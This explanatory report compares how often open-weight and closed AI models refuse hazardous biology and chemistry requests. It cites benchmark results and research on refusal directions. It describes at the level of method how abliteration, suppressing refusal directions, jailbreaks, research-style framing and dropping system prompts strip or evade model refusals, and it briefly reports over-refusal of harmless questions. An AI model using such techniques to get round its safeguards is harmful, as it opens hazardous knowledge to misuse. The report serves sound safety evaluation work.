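# Uncensored and abliterated versions of open-weight AI models in comparisons of biological and chemical refusal

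## What counts as an open-weight release, a derivative and permissiveness?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn a user's text into a reply, so anyone with a copy of them has the working model. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish open-weight large language models. Many of these models can answer many biology and chemistry questions, so evaluators test how often they refuse dangerous ones, often ranking them beside closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators usually test each model as its developer published it, but third parties soon release altered copies that seldom refuse.

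An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one, as most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models only their developer can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code released without restriction. Downloadable weights matter most for refusals because users control the model once they have its weights.

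### From pretraining to someone's computer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, followed the usual path, beginning with pretraining on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first filtered this text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters built for an earlier model. Filtering is meant to limit what a model knows, but it seems to have had little effect here. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. Other developers have had more success, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Technical Problems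 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole scientific domain.

A pretrained checkpoint is a model that continues text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. After pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to reason, use tools and decline a range of requests, by a method it calls deliberative alignment. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes applying the same method to Beam, another open-weight model. The engineers gave a model their written safety policy with a request and collected several answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model removed answers that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining answers so that the reasoning no longer quoted the policy. The engineers then trained Beam on these examples without the policy in the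 prompt, so that it had to learn the principles rather than read them. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the data at this stage. The engineers then used reinforcement learning to reward refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

The official release is the version that comes out of all this, with its refusal training intact. People call both this release and the pretrained checkpoint the "base" model. Engineers who train models usually mean the checkpoint, but Wallace and colleagues write "base gpt-oss" for a model that had already been through safety training, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, contrast "the base model" with uncensored variants of it. A comparison has to start from the official release. A pretrained checkpoint never learned to refuse, so an evaluator who started from it might conclude that removing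 a model's safeguards had changed almost nothing.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a usage policy attached. The refusal training is part of the weights, but the policy is a written condition that cannot stop the model from running. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add further safeguards or revoke access after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept the file can upload it elsewhere.

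A model's size limits who can run it. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the 116.8 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 gigabytes. When a developer has not compressed a model enough for ordinary machines, third parties do so and publish a quantised copy. Such a copy is a derivative, which means any altered or repackaged version of an official release, even if its maker has no interest in refusals.

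Protections differ most at the last step, running the model. A hosting company can add system-level safeguards, which filter requests and answers and monitor for misuse. OpenAI tells developers that they may have to add such safeguards themselves to match the protections in its own products. Someone who runs only the weights at home has none of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a developer supplies filters with the weights, a user can trivially disable them.

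### Altering the prompt and altering the model

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It does not change the model's weights, so it has to work again on each new request. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models, but the provider of a closed model can detect a jailbreak pattern, block it and suspend the user's account.

A derivative's alteration is in its weights, so it applies to every later prompt, however plainly worded, and to every copy of the file. Open and closed models both face jailbreaks, and Casper and colleagues regard this kind of tampering as the additional threat that open weights create.

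Most reasons for altering a model are benign, such as adapting it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Some derivatives refuse less by accident, because fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. An uncensored model is a derivative that someone has deliberately changed, by any method, to refuse less. One method is further training that favours answering. Another is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal and needs no retraining on examples. Evaluators sometimes remove refusals privately to see what the model does without them. "Stripped variant" means any version with its refusals largely gone, whether the community or an evaluator made it.

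A stripped variant takes some skill to make but very little to use. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary people who never work with the weights directly, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They observe that a capable team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. This observation is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

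### How a refusal test works

Permissiveness is how readily a model answers requests that a stated policy says it should decline. Measuring it requires a set of requests, the policy, a grader and a rule for turning grades into a rate. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a biology test from the non-profit SecureBio, uses requests written by specialists in three categories: topics that bear on catastrophic harm, legitimate research that someone could misuse, and ordinary biology. For a general user, its policy is to decline the first two and answer the third. The ordinary questions distinguish a model that follows this policy from one that refuses everything.

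Three other language models then read each answer and vote on whether it contains the specific information the user asked for. A response that contains it counts as an answer even if it is surrounded by warnings, and one that gives only generalities counts as a refusal. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers in substance.

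Both rates depend as much on the test as on the model. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests in general, on its own test, but only 64.6% of the high-risk biology requests in BioTIER. The grader and run settings also matter. On the same biology requests, Marshall and colleagues found a refusal rate of 47.1% for gpt-oss-120b, while Reflection AI found 61.3%. The two teams used different juries, and Reflection AI's included gpt-oss-120b itself. Marshall and colleagues ran the test ten times, and Reflection AI ran it three times. Reflection AI counted blank replies as refusals, whereas Marshall and colleagues graded the model's written reasoning instead when they could recover it. The figures alone do not show which of these differences contributed to the gap. A gap of 14 points is large enough to change a ranking, so rates from separate evaluations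 are not directly comparable.

When a hosting provider's filter blocks a request, BioTIER's graders record a refusal, so the score measures the model and the filter together. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next and cites this as evidence that providers keep modifying their system-level safeguards. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model through a filtered host may therefore credit the model with refusals that someone running the weights directly would never encounter.

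### Willingness, accuracy and uplift

A refusal test measures whether a model will answer a request. Marshall and colleagues state that their test does not score whether an answer is accurate, complete or usable, so a confident but wrong answer counts the same as a correct protocol.

Accuracy needs its own test, usually one made of questions with known answers that models are unlikely to refuse. If the questions are openly hazardous, the score mixes accuracy with refusal. On one free-response biology test, Wallace and colleagues recorded a zero for the published version of gpt-oss because it refused to answer, not because it lacked knowledge. After further training that removed the refusals and added biological skill, it scored above the human expert baseline on the same test.

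Uplift is harder to measure than either. It is how much an answer adds to what a person could do with a library, a search engine or another model. Researchers estimate it by giving people a task and comparing the results of those with and without a particular model. In a small biology trial run by Reflection AI, twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten had Beam and ten had Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Graders scored seventeen of the twenty plans zero. The Kimi K3 group had the higher mean, 6.6 against 0.4, but most of that came from one participant who scored 56.

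Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, and the scores of zero suggest the same. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it compared the two models only with each other and could not show what either adds to ordinary research. The single high score is hard to interpret in such a small sample, and no one tested the plans in a laboratory.

Willingness to answer, correctness and uplift need separate columns. Suppose two hypothetical models, Heron and Wren, each receive the same 100 hazardous chemistry questions. Heron answers 90 and gets 9 right, while Wren answers 30 and gets 24 right. Heron is three times as willing to answer, but Wren gives more than twice as many correct answers. Wren is not necessarily more dangerous, because its uplift may be close to zero if all 24 correct answers are in any undergraduate textbook.

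Suppose somebody removes the refusals from both models, so that they answer every question. If their accuracy stays the same, Heron rises from 9 correct answers to 10, and Wren from 24 to 80. Wren, which looked safer on a refusal test, gains far more correct answers. However, a model's accuracy on the questions it answered may not carry over to those it declined. Reflection AI similarly warns about comparing models on accuracy with refusals excluded, because each model may have answered a different subset of the questions.

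Real models can combine knowledge with a tendency to refuse, as Wren does. In Reflection AI's biology tests of thirteen open models, Beam scored highest on laboratory knowledge of dangerous human pathogens, with 61% against a human expert reference of 31%. It also had the second-highest refusal rate on high-risk requests.

### The published product or the weights

A refusal score for an official release can be read as a fact about the product, describing how the model responds when people use it as supplied. Read this way, it reflects the policy the developer chose and how well the training carried it out. This is useful to know, since Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

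On the other reading, the score describes what the developer has put into the world, and that description may be badly wrong. Wallace and colleagues write that refusal evaluations of open-weight models have "one key flaw: they study the *released* version". Tse and colleagues want risk assessments to follow "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". The two readings differ little for a closed model, since the provider controls the version that people use, but they can differ greatly for an open-weight model. A ranking that lists both kinds of model side by side compares a controlled service with one version among many.

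The upper envelope includes more than the loss of refusals. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who trains the model to be better at biology than it was on release. Testing that scenario would measure capability and show little about permissiveness. A narrower comparison leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and varies only its refusals. It measures how much more often the official release refuses than the versions people can download once its weights are public.

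## How permissive do open-weight releases look when tested as published?

Most official open-weight releases answer more than half of high-risk biology requests, even with their refusal training intact. The most detailed figures come from BioTIER, which SecureBio ran on 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the requests that a model should decline, the highest rate in the test. The highest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%.

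### The BioTIER ranking

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 requests by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds. Of these requests, 398 are high-risk, with 249 in the catastrophic-harm set and 149 in the set on legitimate but exploitable research. The other 144 are about ordinary biology.

Marshall and colleagues sent every request to every model ten times, as a single message without tools, examples or follow-up questions. For models with adjustable reasoning, they used the highest public setting or a generous reasoning allowance. The grading jury was GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. The score is binary, so a partial answer that contains some of the requested content counts the same as a full one.

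The table gives the refusal rates Marshall and colleagues measured for ten of the 52 models on the 398 high-risk requests. They retested four of the closed models on 2 July.

| Model | Weights | First run (April to June 2026) | Second run (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
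| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41.1% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 37.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | – |

The open-weight models all ranked in the lower half, but so did many closed models. In the first run, gpt-oss-120b refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and clearly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 models refused only about 11% to 26% of the requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models about 9% to 12%. A model's age and its developer's priorities seem to affect refusal rates a good deal, whether the model is open or closed.

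Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and most of its mistaken refusals were of harmless questions about sensitive topics. gpt-oss-120b refused far fewer legitimate requests, answering roughly 98% or more.

Twelve high-risk requests on one topic, which SecureBio withholds for safety reasons, got past almost every model's refusal training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them, and 36 of the 52 models, including every open-weight model in the comparison, answered all twelve. An average refusal rate can therefore hide a topic on which a model refuses almost nothing.

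### What several models answer between them

A user who meets a refusal can try another model. To estimate how many requests such a user could get answered, Marshall and colleagues counted a model as refusing a request if it declined in at least seven of the ten runs, and as answering it otherwise. By this rule, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 requests. A second permissive model brought the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. All 52 models refused the other ten requests, nine of which belong to the catastrophic-harm set.

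The seven-in-ten rule somewhat understates how permissive the models are, because a user who is refused can ask again. If one answer in ten runs is enough, only four requests got no answer from any model.

Someone restricted to the leading closed models would get fewer requests answered. In July, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together answered around 60% of the requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total.

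Marshall and colleagues argue that a 96% refusal rate in the leading model matters far less when people can easily access a comparably capable model that refuses only 6% of requests. Their data support the claim about willingness, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly everything, but they don't establish comparable capability because nobody scored whether its answers were right.

### Changes between May and July

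Three of the four closed models that SecureBio retested had changed considerably within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous topics rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's did not change. On ordinary requests, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about two points, so Google had made Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter on dangerous topics with little effect on other users.

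The source of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals also changed. In May, none came from a block at the API, but in July almost all did. Google seems to have put a filter in front of the model, which no developer can do for weights that people have already downloaded.

The drift also makes the ranking less reliable as a single list. SecureBio tested Llama 3.3 70B on 6 April, GLM-5.2 on 24 June, and the other models in between. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about two points if the comparison uses the May run, but trails it by 26 if it uses the July run.

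BioTIER also tested only single-turn requests in English, without jailbreaks. Jailbreaks, longer conversations or other languages might have produced more answers. The researchers describe the share of requests answered as an upper bound on access to information, because some answers will be wrong or useless, but this bound applies only to the kinds of requests and the models they tested. SecureBio plans to add jailbreaks, other languages and a score for answer quality.

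### A government test of the downloaded weights

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to what someone running an open-weight model at home would encounter. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so no hosting company's filter could add refusals. It used a compressed version, apparently the same one that Z.ai runs for its own users. It tested the closed US models with the safeguards that the public encounters.

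For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions, and model graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request. To measure detail, CAISI also scored the share of keywords from a question-specific rubric that appeared in each answer. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. BioTIER gives the same ordering, with GLM-5.2 much less strict than the strictest US models but stricter than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The agreement is reassuring because the two organisations wrote their questions and graded the answers separately.

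Neither of CAISI's scores measures accuracy, but GLM-5.2 is fairly capable in science generally as well as willing to answer. It got 74.5% of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology right, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to them, and many of the jailbreaks made its answers less detailed. However, CAISI warns that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, for example through abliteration, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. CAISI calls its results "a lower bound" because they show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

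### Requests worded as research

BioTIER and CAISI mainly tested whether models decline dangerous questions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to legitimate-looking research requests when only the biological risk changes. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each with three versions for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a target from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. They sent each of the resulting 141 requests to 19 models five times through public APIs.

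The lowest and highest refusal rates both came from open-weight models, 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The Kimi K2.6 figure is hard to reconcile with BioTIER, where the model refused fewer than 30% of the high-risk requests, and with Reflection AI's rerun of BioTIER, where it was among the models that refused 35.9% or less. Kimi K2.6 also refused 91.5% of the RefusalBench tasks about ordinary human proteins, which suggests that biological danger was not what triggered the refusals. A filter applied before the requests reached the model could have caused this pattern, as could the format of the requests. Until someone repeats the test on the downloaded weights, 94.6% is poor evidence that Kimi K2.6 is a strict model.

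To separate good judgement from blanket refusal, Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J. Here it is the refusal rate on the highest-risk tasks minus the refusal rate on the benign ones:

J = (refusal rate, highest-risk tasks) − (refusal rate, benign tasks)

A model that refuses all of the first and none of the second scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the first and 3.0% of the second and had the best score, 0.787. The strictest and most permissive models in the test were about equally poor at distinguishing the tasks. Kimi K2.6, the strictest, refused 95.3% of the first and 91.5% of the second and scored 0.038. Llama 3.3 70B, the most permissive, scored 0.004 because it refused almost nothing.

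J is an imperfect measure of permissiveness because even the highest-risk tasks have legitimate uses. A protein that binds to a toxin, for instance, could be the start of a treatment, so a model that helps with such a task may be following a reasonable policy. The researchers therefore added fifteen requests for procedures with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. They expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these.

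Refusal rates on this set varied widely among the open-weight models. Kimi K2.6 refused every time, Nemotron 3 Super 120B 89.3% of the time, and GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, 73.3%. DeepSeek R1 refused 14.7% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. GPT-5.4 Mini, a closed model, refused only 10.7% of the time, less often than four of these open-weight models.

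Several models that usually refused openly harmful requests rarely refused when the same kind of biology was presented as research. GLM-5's refusal rate fell from 73.3% on the openly harmful requests to 8.9% on the highest-risk design tasks, and Nemotron 3 Super's fell from 89.3% to 6.8%. CAISI saw a similar pattern in cybersecurity with GLM-5.2, which refused most requests with a stated malicious purpose but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits step by step.

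This may help explain a starker result from SaferAI, a safety non-profit that also evaluated GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks or offensive cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The difference between GLM-5.2's zero refusals here and its 33.4% refusal rate in BioTIER could be due to tasks worded as ordinary research. SaferAI's result deserves less weight than the BioTIER and CAISI results because The Next Web relays a TechCrunch report on the work and does not give the number of biology tasks or the grading rules.

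### The filter, the instructions and the middle ground

RefusalBench also gives a reason for caution about the gap between the strictest closed models and the rest, because every refusal by an Anthropic model on its fifteen openly harmful requests was a block by a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their Anthropic results as describing the company's whole service, which may combine the model's training with filters before or after it. BioTIER also counts such blocks as refusals. Part of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 96.4% and gpt-oss-120b at 47.1% may therefore come from filters, which gpt-oss-120b was tested without. Nobody has published a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its filters off, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

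The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator gives a model before the user's request, can matter as much. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of their requests. Overall refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro. These three models had refused almost nothing under the original prompt, so some of the new prompts must have made them much stricter. A company that deploys a permissive model can apparently get many more refusals from it by changing the system prompt, but someone running the weights at home writes their own system prompt and can leave such instructions out.

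Binary scores also don't distinguish partial answers from full ones. RefusalBench's graders had a category for replies that address the task but hold back substantial parts of it. On the highest-risk tasks, DeepSeek R1 never openly refused, but 36.2% of its answers fell into this category. The share was 32.8% for Nemotron 3 Super and 0.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, which complied fully with 98.3% of the tasks. A binary test would rate all three as highly permissive, although a user would get noticeably fuller answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The graders did not check whether the science was correct, so fuller answers are not necessarily more useful.

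### Newer models

Some newer open-weight models refuse more than half of dangerous requests, whereas SecureBio had found none that refused half. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported BioTIER results for thirteen open-weight models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, and Beam and gpt-oss-120b each refused more than 60%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less.

Reflection AI's refusal score for gpt-oss-120b was 14 points higher than SecureBio's. Even if Reflection AI's method inflated every score by that much, Muse Glimmer would still have refused more than 60% of the requests. The stricter models also remained useful for ordinary biology. Beam answered 97.2% of the benign requests, and the others between 97.7% and 100%.

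Developers can evidently train open-weight models to refuse dangerous biology questions about as often as some closed models do, but most have not tried or have not succeeded. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both newer than the versions SecureBio tested, were among the ten models that scored 35.9% or below.

### Chemistry

Comparable figures for chemistry are scarce. BioTIER and RefusalBench cover biology, and CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered biology and cybersecurity. BioTIER has no separate chemical category, though it includes a few toxins listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as ricin and saxitoxin. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical questions.

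Reflection AI's main chemical test measures only knowledge. It consists of 408 multiple-choice questions on topics that border on chemical weapons. The evaluators took whichever letter, A, B, C or D, a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The model did not write a response, so it had no opportunity to refuse. Accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. GLM-5.3 scored highest, and Beam scored 62.4%. These results suggest that open-weight models contain a fair amount of relevant chemical knowledge, but they don't measure how readily the models provide it.

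The nearest thing to a chemical comparison is an older test by Noever and McKee, which used questions about controlled substances. Weidener and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. The test covered only four models, and questions about controlled substances are a weak guide to how a model would handle questions about chemical weapons. Refusal rates vary so much between topics within biology that it would be unsafe to assume a model's rate in biology carries over to chemistry.

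### Official releases only

None of these comparisons reports a result for an uncensored or abliterated version. SecureBio's list of 52 models, RefusalBench's list of 19 and Reflection AI's list of 13 contain only developers' own releases. The Next Web mentions that people can remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, but it doesn't describe SaferAI testing a version without them.

CAISI says most explicitly that it tested every model with its own safeguards active and did not test any version from which someone had removed them. Marshall and colleagues list jailbreaks, longer conversations and other languages among the things they did not test, but they do not mention altered weights. Removing the safeguards can lower DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate only slightly, because the official release already answers about 94% of the dangerous requests. It could lower the rate much more for gpt-oss-120b or Muse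 Glimmer, which refuse many more of the requests.

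## Why can refusals be removed without removing knowledge?

Refusal training does not erase the biology or chemistry that a model learned in pretraining. In many models, a fairly small internal signal largely determines whether the model refuses, and someone with the weights can suppress that signal while leaving most of the rest of the model intact. Researchers disagree about whether there is one such signal or several, which affects how completely anyone can remove refusals.

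### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, the activations depend on the prompt and exist only while the model is running.

Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that features of a text, such as its topic, language or sentiment, correspond to directions in this space. The further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Moving a marker due east on a map doesn't change its north–south position. Similarly, changing a model's activations along one direction should not affect features whose directions are at right angles to it, at least at that layer.

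### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that refusal has its own direction. They studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they identified one direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested whether it controlled refusal.

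The researchers first suppressed the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful requests of many kinds. Models that had refused nearly all of them now refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers, so the direction was necessary for refusal. The researchers then strengthened the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction was therefore also sufficient to cause refusal.

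Arditi and colleagues also showed that permanently editing the weights has the same effect as suppressing the direction during use. This edit is the basis of abliteration. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some change is unsurprising because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse. None of these tests covers hazardous biology or chemistry specifically.

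### Knowledge behind a refusal

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on dangerous subjects in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They tested two models with 8 billion parameters on all 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP, which serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The questions cover biology (1,273), chemistry (408) and cybersecurity (1,987). Each was asked once with the answer options and several times without them.

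Without answer options, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 1%. The models almost never refused when given the options. They chose the right answer about as often on questions they had refused in the open form as on questions they had never refused, so a refusal did not indicate that the model lacked the knowledge.

The researchers then removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Its multiple-choice answers hardly changed, but it became less likely to refuse the open-ended questions. We would expect this if refusal controls whether the model uses its knowledge rather than whether it has that knowledge. However, choosing the right option is much easier than writing a correct laboratory procedure, so the result shows that some hazardous knowledge survives but doesn't show that the modified model would give usable answers.

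Refusal also seems to be separate from a model's internal representation of harm. The 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models classify harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction usually made them refuse without changing that classification. Retraining models to accept harmful requests barely affected their internal representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. These results concern harmful requests in general.

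A model with its refusals removed may still internally represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. A hosting company could use that signal in a system-level safeguard.

Removing refusals can change a model's judgement in areas unrelated to safety, according to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). The paper compared official and abliterated versions of two models on 21,600 predictions of whether a share price would rise or fall. The official versions never refused this task, so any difference was a side effect. The abliterated versions still followed the instructions well, but they predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model and 7.4 in the other. This is one reason to measure a modified version's accuracy instead of assuming that it matches the official release.

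### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that each controlled refusal. These regions had up to five dimensions, and larger models seemed to have regions with more dimensions. They also found that two directions at right angles could still affect each other in later layers, so the map comparison holds only approximately.

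They therefore looked for directions that stayed independent throughout the model, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these directions at once produced more answers to harmful requests. Suppressing four or more worked better than suppressing the single direction found by the 2024 method, although the gains then tapered off. If these directions had all been versions of one mechanism, suppressing more of them should have added little.

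Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found backup mechanisms for refusal. They split the activations of two small models into thousands of narrower features and looked for those they had to suppress before a model would answer harmful requests. Some of these features became active only after the researchers suppressed others. When the researchers left 77 such features unsuppressed in Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 372 of 861 harmful requests, down from roughly 600.

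*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. It compares eleven types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each type had its own direction, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

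Yet strengthening almost any of these directions made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited the law or pointed out that it was not human. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with smaller features specific to each type.

Their removal experiments fit this account. The table shows the share of refused requests that each model stopped refusing after the researchers removed a direction. The mixed direction came from examples of all eleven types.

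| Model | Direction for one type of refusal | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

The low figures for single types should be read with some caution. The direction for general safety refusals, which most resembles the one Arditi and colleagues found, overturned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, Joad and colleagues report that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse. The two results may come from different sets of requests, but they are hard to reconcile.

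Other work supports a dominant shared refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, mapped a refusal direction from one model into others with quite different architectures. Removing it made those models answer harmful requests, although the effect was weaker in one architecture. *Minionese* (2026) tested three models in many languages and found that refusal across languages was effectively one-dimensional.

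### How complete can removal be?

If a single direction controls refusal, suppressing it should remove nearly all refusals, from questions about toxins to requests for defamatory articles. One abliterated version would then be enough to show which requests a model can be made to answer. If several mechanisms contribute, a single edit should leave some refusals in place, probably more on some topics than on others. A more thorough edit would get more answers, so an evaluator who tested only one abliterated version would underestimate how much the model can be made to answer.

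The evidence so far fits a strong common signal alongside weaker ones. If so, most refusals should be fairly easy to remove, and the last few harder. Neither Joad and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues isolated biological or chemical refusals, so it is unclear whether these have a direction of their own. Epifantsev and colleagues derived their refusal direction from general harmful requests, and it still affected refusals of WMDP questions, so biological and chemical refusals overlap at least partly with other refusals. Most of this research used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

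Some refusals may depend on the system prompt. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that one component of a layer handles refusals learned in training and another handles those prompted by the operator's instructions. After Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B, it answered 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The higher figure better reflects what someone running the weights at home could get, since they can leave the system prompt out.

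The training data may explain why the signal is so concentrated. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that many training examples begin a refusal with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets measures their variety with a quantity called stable rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of examples is spread. For the opening tokens of the refusals, it is

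stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 10 if ten opening tokens are equally common. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, more varied openings tended to spread the refusal signal over more directions and make it harder to remove by suppressing a single direction.

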